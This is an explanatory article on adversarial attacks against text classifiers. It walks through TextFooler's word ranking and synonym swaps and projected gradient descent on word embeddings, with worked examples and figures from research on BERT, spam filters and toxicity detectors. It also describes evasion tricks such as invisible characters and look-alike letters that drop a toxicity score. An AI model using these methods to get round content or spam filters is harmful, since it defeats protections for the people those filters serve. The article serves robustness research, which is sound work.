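# Projected gradient descent and TextFooler: adversarial changes to text and how their meaning is preserved

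## What an adversarial text is, and why no change to text is invisible

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model err, although the correct answer stays the same. An adversarial text is a written example, such as a film review, news item or phone message with a few words or characters altered so that a language model judges it differently but a reader does not. Researchers make such texts to learn how much of a model's accuracy on ordinary test data holds up under attack. Spammers make them to get past filters. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested phone messaging apps, commercial filtering services and freely downloadable models, and found all of them vulnerable to altered messages.

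TextFooler produces adversarial text by replacing words with others that have similar meanings. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the numbers that represent the words, and its user then has to find a way to turn the changed numbers back into a sentence. Both PGD and the idea of an adversarial example come from research on images.

### Images, where a change can be too small to see

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph that would make a neural network give it a wrong label of their choosing. In this way they made AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time, label a random selection of photographs as ostriches. The typical pixel value changed by about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very hard to see. In a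 test on handwritten digits, a network was still right about half the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large made it wrong every time.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Many small changes to an input can add up to a large change inside a network, even if each is finer than one of the 256 levels that an 8-bit image uses for a pixel value. Suppose part of a network multiplies each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adds the results. An attacker who may shift each number by at most $\epsilon$ can use the full $\epsilon$ every time and give each shift the same sign as its weight. Every shift then raises the sum, by $\epsilon m n$ in total, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. This total can be large even when $\epsilon$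 is small, because $n$ can be enormous. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, so shifts of 0.007 raise the sum by roughly 1,050 times the average size of a weight.

Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to it for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method puts the gradient of the network's loss where the weights stood:

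$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

The loss $J$ measures how wrong the output is, and the gradient $\nabla_x J$ lists how fast $J$ rises as each input number rises. In one example, a single step with $\epsilon = 0.007$ changed the classifier GoogLeNet's label for a picture from "panda" to "gibbon". That $\epsilon$ is about one level of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet converts the image to its own number format. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints the example.

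### Text, where every change is a whole symbol

A pixel can change slightly, from level 130 to level 131, but there are no intermediate steps between words like *film* and *movie*. Text consists of tokens, which are separate units such as words, pieces of words or characters, and the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole character. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) point out that two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable, so the definition of an adversarial example that works for images has no clear counterpart for text. In their example, they used a version of BERT, a language model from Google, trained to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Adding one letter, to change *film* to *films* in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", flipped the model's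 label.

The one real exception arises because computers store text as numeric codes, and different codes can display the same mark or no mark at all. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) typed "paypal" into Google Translate with a look-alike Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin *a*, and the Russian output was the word for "father". They also added letters to the sentence "You are a coward and a fool", each followed by a backspace code that removes it from the display. A toxicity detector's score for the sentence fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. Salman and colleagues sent altered messages between real phones and found that invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but codes that reverse the display order did not.

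So an edit can be invisible to a reader, but a program that inspects the character codes can still detect it. Software can delete invisible characters or map look-alikes to standard letters before the model receives the text, although Boucher and colleagues caution that some applications cannot use every such step. Attacks that rely on these characters leave the visible wording unchanged. TextFooler changes the wording, as does PGD once its output has been turned into a sentence, so readers can see the changed words.

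Every change to text is visible, so "imperceptible" has to describe the reader's judgement, either that the reader would not object to the new text or that they would not notice anyone had tampered with it. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, part of the documentation for TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks, divides attacks by the kind of similarity they aim for. The new text may look similar to the original, as with a plausible typing error, or have a similar meaning, as with a paraphrase.

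An adversarial change must at least preserve the label, meaning that readers still give the altered text its original label. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the sentence "this was a good movie". If *bad* replaces *good*, the model ought to change its answer, so the new sentence is not an adversarial example. Preserving the whole meaning is usually a stricter requirement, since a review can lose much of its content and remain favourable. Occasionally, though, a change preserves the meaning but not the label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English, where replacing *why* with *wherefore* keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

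A reader may also agree with the label and still suspect that a computer has altered the text. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example in which TextFooler changed a review's description of a film from "a charming and often affecting journey" to "a cutie and often afflicts journey". A reader can perhaps still guess that the reviewer was pleased, but would hardly guess that a person wrote the sentence. Morris and colleagues sort the possible requirements for an adversarial text into meaning, grammar, similar spelling and absence of suspicion. How much suspicion matters depends on the setting. They mention people who download pirated documents, who know that somebody has altered the file and do not mind as long as it says the same thing.

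### From tokens to a label, and what a gradient reveals

A text classifier first converts text into numbers. It splits the text into tokens, often pieces of words so that rare words can still be represented, and looks up each token's embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) attacked word-based networks that use 200 numbers per vector, so a three-word review enters the network as 600 numbers. BERT uses 768 per token. The network's layers combine these vectors to produce one raw score per label. The softmax then exponentiates each raw score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the probabilities used as confidence scores. Raw scores of 2.0 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative" become 82% and 18%, so the classifier outputs "positive".

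The loss for one text is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. Training changes the model's parameters to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and changes the input to raise it. For an image the gradient gives the recipe directly, pixel by pixel: brighter here, darker there. For text the gradient attaches to the numbers in the embeddings, and what an attacker can calculate from it is an estimate of what a swap would do. If token $a$ has the embedding $e_a$ and a possible substitute $b$ has $e_b$, then

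$$\Delta J \approx \nabla_{e_a} J \cdot (e_b - e_a)$$

HotFlip uses an estimate of this kind, mostly to swap characters. It needs only one forward and one backward pass through the model to rank every possible swap at every position. Without the gradient, an attacker would have to try the swaps one by one, which would take 600,000 trials for a 20-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000 words. In one example from Ebrahimi and colleagues, changing *mood* to *mooP* changed the model's label for a news item about Soweto from "World" to "Sci/Tech", with 95% confidence.

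The estimate is less reliable for text than for images. Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) note in *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* that it assumes a nearly linear loss around the original input, but the jump from one word to another can be long. Worse, the gradient may point anywhere in the embedding space, where only a finite set of points corresponds to actual tokens. An attacker who simply follows the gradient arrives at a vector that represents no word, and replacing it with the nearest real word may make the sentence meaningless.

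HotFlip's results suggest that few adversarial changes remain when the substitutes have to be acceptable words. Its character version succeeded on more than 90% of news items, even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only errors that the classifier made with at least 90% confidence. In the word version, they required each substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word and a closely similar embedding, and they did not replace function words. With one or two swaps per sentence, they found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had got right. The gap is very wide, although the comparison is loose because the two experiments used different models and datasets.

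### What the attacker can see

Whether an attacker can use gradients depends on their access to the target model, the model under attack. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's parameters and can compute gradients. With score-based access, the attacker can submit texts and see only the confidence scores, and with decision-based access, only the final label. Many authors call both of these last cases "black-box". Salman and colleagues tested spam filters of both kinds. The phone apps either flag a message or do not, whereas a service called Spam Hunter returns a score from 0 to 10.

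White-box access to a commercial product is often unrealistic. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the main reason to study it anyway, which is to test a system against the worst case. An attacker without access can also compute gradients on a similar model and produce text that may also work on the real target.

Score-based attackers have to query the target model many times. Zang, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Attack*, cite one such attack that needed an average of more than 2,000 queries per adversarial example, which they consider impractical against a live service. TextFooler, also score-based, needs far fewer queries on short texts. Jin and colleagues report an average of 166 per film review against BERT. Zang and colleagues also describe blind attacks, which use no feedback from the target and mostly succeed less often.

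### Counting successes

Three measures are common in this research. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs for which the attack finds an adversarial example. After-attack accuracy is the model's accuracy when each successful adversarial example replaces its original. The perturbation rate is the share of words changed.

The success rate follows from the two accuracies:

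$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{original accuracy} - \text{after-attack accuracy}}{\text{original accuracy}}$$

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 short film reviews, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. BERT classified 860 of the reviews correctly before the attack and 115 of those correctly after it, so the attack succeeded on 745 of 860, or 86.6%. The perturbation rate, the share of words changed, was 16.7%, or three to four words in an average review of 20 words.

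Dividing by original accuracy keeps errors the model was already making from counting as the attacker's successes. In an example from TextAttack's documentation, the model misclassified 43 of 200 reviews before the attack. The attack succeeded on 128 of the remaining 157, a rate of 81.5%, and after-attack accuracy was 29 out of 200, or 14.5%. If a model is poor enough to begin with, we can learn almost nothing about an attack from after-attack accuracy alone. Spam Hunter, for example, caught under 15% of the unaltered spam that Salman and colleagues sent it.

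Software computes all these figures. It counts a text as a success if the text changed the model's label and passed whatever automatic filters the attack applies, even if no one has read it. Roth and colleagues warn that loosening the filters is enough to raise the success rate, so rates from attacks with different filters are not comparable.

### Searching among words, or following gradients among vectors

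TextFooler works only with text. It deletes each word in turn to see how far the model's confidence in the correct label drops, then tries close synonyms, starting with the word that mattered most, until the label changes. It needs only the model's confidence scores, but it may pick a synonym that does not fit the sentence. PGD changes the embeddings, much as an image attack changes pixels. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes the image version as the fast gradient sign method in many steps. Each step follows the gradient towards a higher loss, and a projection then pulls the result back if it has strayed outside the permitted distance from the original. For text, that distance is the radius $\epsilon$ around the original vectors. Unlike TextFooler, PGD can adjust every position in the sentence at once, but it requires white-box access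 and the vectors it produces generally match no words. The point it finds may therefore change the model's label without corresponding to any sentence.

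## How TextFooler chooses and replaces words

TextFooler doesn't have to convert vectors back into words, but there are far too many possible texts for it to try them all. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) points out that if each of a text's $W$ words has $T$ possible substitutes, there are $(T+1)^W - 1$ ways to alter the text. A 20-word review with 50 substitutes per word can be altered in about $10^{34}$ ways. TextFooler makes the search manageable by ranking the words first, then deciding on each one in turn without revisiting it.

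### Scoring each word by deleting it

To rank the words, TextFooler deletes each in turn and puts it back before deleting the next. Jin and colleagues define the importance of word $w$ in text $X$ as

$$I_w = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}) & \text{if the answer stays } Y \\[4pt] \big[F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big] + \big[F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big] & \text{if the answer changes to } \bar Y \end{cases}$$

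Here $F_Y(X)$ is the model's confidence in the correct label $Y$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word. Suppose a model with two labels gives a positive review 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative". Deleting one word cuts "positive" to 0.40, so "negative" rises to 0.60 and becomes the model's answer. The correct label loses 0.50 and the wrong one gains 0.50, so the word's importance is 1.00. If deleting the word cut "positive" only to 0.60, the answer would stay the same and the importance would be 0.30.

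*Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes TextFooler with only the upper line of this formula. Omitting the lower line doesn't change the order of the words when there are two labels. Any deletion that flips the answer lowers the correct label's score more than any deletion that doesn't, so the lower line only doubles scores that were already the highest.

With more than two labels, the full formula can rank words differently from its upper line alone. Suppose a news classifier gives 0.50 to the correct label, "World", and 0.30 to "Business". Deleting one word lowers "World" to 0.38 and raises "Business" to 0.42. Deleting another lowers "World" to 0.35 but spreads the difference over several labels, so "World" remains the top label. The full formula scores these words 0.24 and 0.15, while the upper line alone would score them 0.12 and 0.15.

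The program that Jin and colleagues released replaces the word with a placeholder for an unknown word instead of deleting it. When a user asked about this on GitHub, the reply was that tests of both methods had shown no obvious difference. Yoo and colleagues also found that the two methods performed about equally well.

TextFooler then sorts the words by importance and drops stop words, which are common words such as *the* and *when*, because replacing them would damage the grammar. The stop-word list that TextAttack takes from the released program includes *not*, *never*, *no* and *nobody*, so the attack also cannot reverse a sentence's meaning by swapping its negation. TextFooler computes the ranking only once, on the original text, so a word does not move up the list if an earlier swap makes the model rely on it more.

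### Finding words with a similar meaning

TextFooler looks up as many as 50 of the most important word's nearest neighbours in a table of word vectors. The attacker supplies this table, which is separate from the target model's embeddings. The attacker can therefore compute every word's neighbours in advance, without querying the model.

Ordinary word vectors would be a poor choice for finding replacements, because training places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, and opposites often do. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* that in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, the five nearest neighbours of *expensive* included *cheaper* and *inexpensive*, and the nearest neighbour of *east* was *west*. Replacing a word with its opposite, such as *good* with *bad*, can change the text's correct label.

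Counter-fitting, their remedy, adjusts finished vectors with the help of lists of known synonyms and antonyms. It measures the distance $d$ between two words as one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors, which gives 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The new distances $d'$ should make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_{\text{antonyms}} \max(0,\, 1 - d') \;+\; \sum_{\text{synonyms}} d' \;+\; \sum_{\text{old neighbours}} \max(0,\, d' - d)$$

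Each antonym pair adds to the sum until its vectors are at least at right angles, and each synonym pair adds to it until its vectors point the same way. The last term preserves much of the other information in the vectors by penalising changes that move words away from their original neighbours. Mrkšić and colleagues used 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, and the adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop.

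After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of *expensive* were *costly*, *pricy*, *overpriced*, *pricey* and *afford*. The list no longer included opposites, but *afford* is not a synonym. The new neighbours of *British* included *London* and *BBC*. TextFooler may consider words well beyond the fifth in such a list, as long as they meet a minimum similarity.

A word also has the same neighbours in every sentence, whichever sense the writer meant. Jin and colleagues give the example "One man shows the ransom money to the other", in which TextFooler replaced *shows* with *testify*. *Testify* is close to *show* in the sense of giving evidence, but here the man is letting someone see the money.

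Filters remove some of these unsuitable replacements before they reach the target model. One compares the replacement's part of speech with that of the original word. Another uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a passage into a single vector, to score how similar the altered text is to the earlier version.

### Keeping one candidate

TextFooler puts each remaining candidate into the text and queries the target model. If any candidate changes the label, TextFooler keeps the one whose text is most similar to the original, according to USE, and the attack succeeds. If none does, it keeps the candidate that most lowers the model's confidence in the correct label and moves on to the next word. If no candidate lowers the confidence, it leaves the word unchanged. The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list without changing the label.

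Under these rules, TextFooler picks the most similar candidate only at the final swap. At every earlier word, it picks the most damaging candidate that passed the filters. In an attack that changes four words, three of the replacements are therefore chosen purely for their effect on the model. That may be one reason for substitutions as odd as *cutie* for *charming*.

### One attack, step by step

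Jin and colleagues show what TextFooler did to a film review that a small neural network had correctly labelled negative:

> The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality.

TextFooler changed three words, and the network labelled the result positive:

> The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality.

They give only the two sentences and the labels. The scores and rejected candidates below are invented to illustrate the steps.

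Suppose the network's confidence in "negative" is 0.92 at the start. Without *contrived* it falls to 0.45 and the answer becomes "positive", so the importance of *contrived* is 0.47 + 0.47 = 0.94. Deleting *situations*, *impossibly*, *totally* or *estranged* does not change the answer, and these words score 0.22, 0.18, 0.14 and 0.12. *Characters*, *cast* and *reality* score 0.05 or less. *The*, *in*, *are* and *from* are stop words. TextFooler now works down the list:

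| Word | Candidates left after filtering, with the resulting confidence in "negative" | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| *contrived* | *engineered* 0.71, *manufactured* 0.78, *fabricated* 0.83 | Replace with *engineered* |
| *situations* | *circumstances* 0.60, *conditions* 0.66 | Replace with *circumstances* |
| *impossibly* | *unbelievably* 0.64 | Keep *impossibly*, because 0.64 is higher than 0.60 |
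| *totally* | *wholly* 0.41, *fully* 0.46, *completely* 0.58 | Replace with *fully* |

Both *wholly* and *fully* lower the model's confidence in "negative" below 0.50, which changes its answer. *Wholly* lowers it further, but TextFooler chooses *fully* if USE gives its sentence a higher similarity score, say 0.93 against 0.90. The attack then stops without trying to replace *estranged*. It has changed a quarter of the words and used 22 queries (one for the original review, 12 for the ranking and nine for the candidates).

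A reader would probably still call the review negative, since "estranged from reality" is a criticism. But the new review is milder than the original because *engineered* is much less critical than *contrived*.

### Why queries grow with the length of the text

TextFooler queries the model once for the original text, once per word to rank the words, and at most 50 times per word to try replacements, so an attack needs at most 51 queries per word plus one. The real number is much lower, because the filters discard many candidates and most attacks succeed before trying every candidate. Against BERT, attacks averaged 166 queries for the short movie reviews, 1,134 for reviews of about 215 words, and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. That is roughly eight queries per word for the shortest texts and five for the others.

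Without a ranking, a greedy search would have to try every remaining word again after each swap. Longer texts have more words to try in each round and usually need more rounds, so the number of queries grows with the square of the length. Yoo and colleagues compared the two approaches on Yelp reviews, with BERT as the target and the same candidates and filters for both. The search that ranked words by deletion averaged 189 queries and succeeded on 33.7% of the reviews, while the full greedy search averaged 810 and succeeded on 39.5%. Both success rates are low partly because the filters were very strict.

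For very short texts, the ranking can use more queries than it saves. In the SNLI dataset, a model must judge whether the second sentence of a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. TextFooler alters only the second sentence, which has about eight words. Yoo and colleagues measured 22 queries with the ranking and seven with the full greedy search.

### How much the ranking contributes

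Jin and colleagues tested the ranking by removing it. They picked words at random instead, but kept the share of changed words the same and chose the replacements as before. BERT then withstood most of the attacks:

| Texts | Accuracy before the attack | After the attack, words ranked | After the attack, words random | Share of words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% |
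| AG News (short news items) | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 22.0% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.5% |

For the film reviews, the attack success rate drops from 86.6% to 20.6%. But the size of this drop depends on the fixed share of changed words. If an attack may change only three or four words in a review and picks them at random, most of the changes have little effect.

Yoo and colleagues also tried a random order, but let the attack continue until it had tried every word. The order then mattered far less. Against BERT, with candidates from counter-fitted vectors, switching from ranked to random order lowered the success rate from 33.7% to 29.9% on Yelp and from 18.5% to 18.3% on SNLI, but raised it from 17.0% to 17.6% on short film reviews. The largest drop in any of their comparisons was about 20 percentage points, on Yelp with candidates from HowNet, a database of word meanings. Their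 stricter filters make the two experiments hard to compare directly, but together the results suggest that the ranking mainly reduces how many words an attack has to change and has less effect on whether it can succeed.

Evidence also suggests that the effect of deleting a word is a poor predictor of the effect of replacing it with a synonym. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) tested attacks on a network trained on long film reviews. Replacing words in reading order lowered accuracy to 10.0% and changed 15.1% of the words. Ranking words by importance, measured by substituting a placeholder for each word instead of deleting it, did only slightly better, with 9.6% accuracy and 14.4% of the words changed. The paper's own method, PWWS, also takes into account how far each word's best synonym lowers the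 model's confidence. It lowered accuracy to 5.5% and changed only 3.8% of the words. The reduction in words changed was smaller on the other models and datasets.

PWWS has to test the synonyms of every word before it can rank the words, which takes many queries. Yoo and colleagues found that PWWS used more queries than the full greedy search in 8 of 15 comparisons, and that the full greedy search succeeded slightly more often on average.

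### What a greedy search can miss

TextFooler never reconsiders a swap. In the invented example above, the label might still be "positive" if *situations* were restored in the finished text, but the program does not check. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, note that replacing words in order of importance can lead to unnecessary changes for this reason. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) presents a search that can undo an earlier swap or exchange it for another, and that had consistently higher success rates than a plain greedy search.

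TextFooler can also miss swaps that work only as a pair. Suppose each of two swaps slightly raises the model's confidence in the correct label, but together they change its answer. TextFooler rejects the first swap and so never tries the pair. Beam search lowers this risk by carrying several versions of the text forward instead of one. With eight versions, Yoo and colleagues raised the success rate on Yelp from TextFooler's 33.7% to 42.7%, but the average number of queries rose from 189 to 5,546. Beam search also changed the smallest share of words among the methods they compared.

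Lei, Wu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to find it every time. They also showed that if each swap adds less to the wrong label's score the more swaps the text already contains, a greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest score possible with the same number of swaps.

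This guarantee is of little use for TextFooler. Lei and colleagues proved that the condition holds for two simplified types of network, but neither resembles BERT, and the condition fails when two swaps work only together. The guarantee also assumes a search that compares all the remaining words at every step. Even where it applies, 63% may be too low to change the model's answer. For example, if the best swaps would raise the wrong label's score to 0.75, the search is guaranteed to reach only 0.47, which is not enough when the model has two labels.

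### Where other attacks find their words

Researchers still commonly compare other attacks with TextFooler, and *destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla language models, calls it a standard baseline. Many other word-swapping attacks differ from it mainly in where they get their candidate replacement words.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) used counter-fitted vectors before TextFooler did. It took only a word's eight nearest neighbours and kept the four most likely in context, according to a language model. Its genetic attack picks words at random and maintains a population of 60 altered texts. It repeatedly combines and alters these texts, favouring those closest to success. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) takes a similar approach, using a genetic search guided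 by GloVe vectors.

PWWS takes its candidates from WordNet, a large database of English words and their synonyms. A listed synonym can still be wrong for the sentence. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, a fan calls a film "funny as hell", and PWWS changes *funny* to *laughable*. The model's answer switches from positive to negative, but a reader might well take the new word as an insult too. PWWS also replaces names with others of the same type that are frequent in texts with a different label. A news item may then keep its topic, and therefore its correct label, but change in meaning because it names the wrong country.

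In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) get candidate replacements from a masked language model, which is trained to fill in hidden words from their context. Unlike TextFooler's neighbour lists, these suggestions depend on the sentence. The original word stays visible to the model, because if *cat* were hidden in "I like the cat", *dog* would fit just as well. On Yelp reviews, BERT-Attack changed 4.1% of the words and TextFooler 12.8%, and they left BERT with similar accuracies of 5.1% and 6.6%, respectively.

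A replacement word may fit the sentence but have the wrong meaning. Li and colleagues found that BERT does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so they used a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers. Fazla and colleagues also took candidates from a masked language model, and they let their attack delete words. Human judges who read a sample of the results found that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The sample was a hard case because nearly all of it came from attacks on a model trained to resist them, but Fazla and colleagues suspect that the masked language model's suggestions caused many of the changes in meaning.

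## How projected gradient descent perturbs word vectors

Unlike TextFooler, which only ever tries real words, PGD leaves text behind at its first step and works on the embeddings.

### The method for images

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, begin by fixing which changes an attacker may make. For images, they let each pixel value change by at most $\epsilon$. PGD then searches within that limit for the change that raises the loss most:

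1. Start at a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, and move every pixel by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a pixel is now further than $\epsilon$ from its original value, move it back to the limit. This is the projection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times.

The word "descent" is confusing here because the attack increases the loss. It does this by performing gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

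On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, Mądry and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.3 and ran 40 steps of 0.01. Forty steps in one direction would move a pixel by 0.4, but the projection limits the change to 0.3.

An attacker finds worse errors with many small steps than with one large step because the gradient is accurate only near the point where it is computed. Mądry and colleagues showed this with an image classifier that they had trained on small colour photographs to resist attack. Its accuracy was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% against 20 steps.

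The random start guards against the search getting stuck in a poor spot. For each of several images, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many points, often far apart, but with nearly the same loss. The team conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. PGD has since become a standard test for image models. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) observe that research on text has no equally well-founded counterpart.

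### The same steps on embeddings

For a sentence, let $X$ be the table of its embeddings, with one vector per token, and let $\delta$ be a table of the same size that holds the changes. The model receives $X + \delta$ instead of $X$. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, who use PGD to train language models and not to attack them, give the update as

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\, \frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|}\right)$$

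Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss at $X + \delta_t$. Dividing it by its own length $\|g_t\|$ keeps only its direction, so every step has length $\alpha$. The length of a table of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary Euclidean distance. The permitted changes therefore form a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the original sentence. The projection $\Pi$ leaves a change alone if it lies inside the ball, and otherwise shortens it to length $\epsilon$ without turning it:

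$$\Pi(v) = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \|v\| \le \epsilon \\[2pt] \epsilon\, v / \|v\| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a text has one token whose embedding has two numbers, the ball has radius 1 and the step size is 0.6. After some steps the change is $\delta = (0.5, 0.5)$, and the gradient points in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The next step adds $0.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48)$, which gives $(0.86, 0.98)$. This has length 1.30, which is outside the ball, so the projection divides both numbers by 1.30 to bring the change back to the edge, at about $(0.66, 0.75)$. If the gradient keeps the same direction, the next step and projection give $(0.64, 0.77)$, and later ones move the change along the edge towards $(0.6, 0.8)$.

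All the tokens in a longer text share one radius. With 20 tokens and a radius of 1, PGD could move a single vector by 1 or all 20 by about 0.22 each. The update doesn't favour leaving most words unchanged, so in practice it moves nearly all of them.

PGD is cheap in one respect. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the model, however many tokens the text has.

### Why the result is not a sentence

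PGD almost never stops exactly on a real token's embedding. The obvious fix is to round each perturbed vector to the nearest token's embedding.

In an invented vocabulary of four words, again with two numbers each, the original word is *boring*, from a negative film review. The change from the example above moves its vector from $(2.0, 1.0)$ to $(2.66, 1.75)$. With a radius of 2 and a gradient that keeps pointing in the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, PGD would end near $(3.2, 2.6)$.

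| Word | Embedding | Distance from *boring* | Distance from the moved vector, radius 1 | Distance from the moved vector, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *boring* | (2.0, 1.0) | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| *exciting* | (0.8, 2.0) | 1.56 | 1.88 | 2.47 |
| *tedious* | (3.2, −0.2) | 1.70 | 2.02 | 2.80 |
| *parking* | (3.6, 3.2) | 2.72 | 1.73 | 0.72 |

With a radius of 1, the nearest word is still *boring*, so rounding restores the original review and undoes any change PGD had made to the model's answer. With a radius of 2, the nearest word is *parking*, so "a boring film" becomes "a parking film". *Tedious*, the one good substitute, is not the nearest word in either case.

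Rounding after every step would be even worse. In this direction, *parking* becomes nearer than *boring* only beyond a distance of about 1.36 from *boring*. Three steps of 0.6 add up to 1.8, which is far enough, but an attacker who rounded each time would return to *boring* after every step. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make the same point about their own attack in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* One small step leaves the decoded text unchanged, so the search has to continue from the moved vector and let the steps add up.

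Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and this makes it harder to reach a suitable word. Suppose a neighbouring word lies at distance $d$, and the vector moves at an angle $\theta$ to the line that leads there. It becomes closer to the neighbour than to its starting point only after travelling

$$\frac{d}{2\cos\theta}$$

If a perturbation moves a word's vector straight towards a neighbouring word's vector, the moved vector becomes closer to the neighbour than to the original once it has covered half the distance between them. If it moves at 83 degrees to that direction, it has to travel more than four times the distance between them. Such angles are normal in high dimensions, since two random directions in a 256-dimensional space usually lie within about seven degrees of a right angle.

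A gradient's direction does not seem to point towards words, although it is not random. In *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018) looked for the word closest to the direction of each change. For *practise*, in a sentence with a grammatical error, the closest word was the misspelling *UNFORTUNETELY*. They conclude that the changes barely matched the direction of any existing word.

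Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, found that perturbed word vectors in film reviews tended to stay closest to the original word. One of the methods they compared limited the perturbation of a whole review to a radius of 5. The reviews averaged about 240 words, so an even split would move each vector by only 0.32. However, they chose these settings to train a good classifier, and an attacker could choose a larger radius.

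Experiments with real attacks show both failures from the invented example. *TextBugger* (2018) reports that a single gradient step followed by rounding succeeded on only 25% to 41% of film reviews, depending on the classifier and the dataset. It changed between 4% and 11% of the words, which suggests that rounding returned most of the others to the original words. The paper's own attack, also called TextBugger, edits words and characters directly and succeeded on 80% to 95%. Its edits include misspellings and split words, so part of its advantage comes from having more ways to alter a text.

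Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, attacked a classifier of short Yelp reviews by taking gradient steps on the embeddings and then rounding. They used BLEU, a score of word overlap from 0 to 100, to measure how much of the original wording survived. The classifier started with 96.8% accuracy. When the attack lowered this to 93.0%, the successful examples had a BLEU score of 34.6. When it lowered accuracy to 72.7%, the score was 2.7, so almost none of the original wording was left. TextFooler lowered accuracy to a similar 73.6% with a score of 88.5.

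*Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021) describes the output of such rounding as "word-salad" and attributes it to the method treating all tokens as equally vulnerable. This description fits the results of Xu and colleagues better than those for TextBugger, where most words survived. Step size probably explains the difference.

### What the radius guarantees

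For images, Mądry and colleagues chose a radius to capture how similar two images look to a person, and anyone can check the choice by looking at the altered image. The radius does this only when it is small. They point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can turn any image into a uniform grey.

People cannot check an altered embedding in the same way, because it is not text they can read. Zhu and colleagues keep the radius small "to preserve the semantics", and assume that the model's answer should then stay the same. That assumption may be reasonable for training, where the aim is a model that generalises better, but it is unclear what a vector that matches no word would mean.

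If the radius is less than half the distance from each word to its nearest neighbour, rounding always returns the original text. In the invented vocabulary, the nearest neighbour of *boring* is 1.56 away, so with any radius below 0.78 the perturbed vector rounds back to *boring*. The meaning is then preserved only because the text has not changed, which means the attack has failed.

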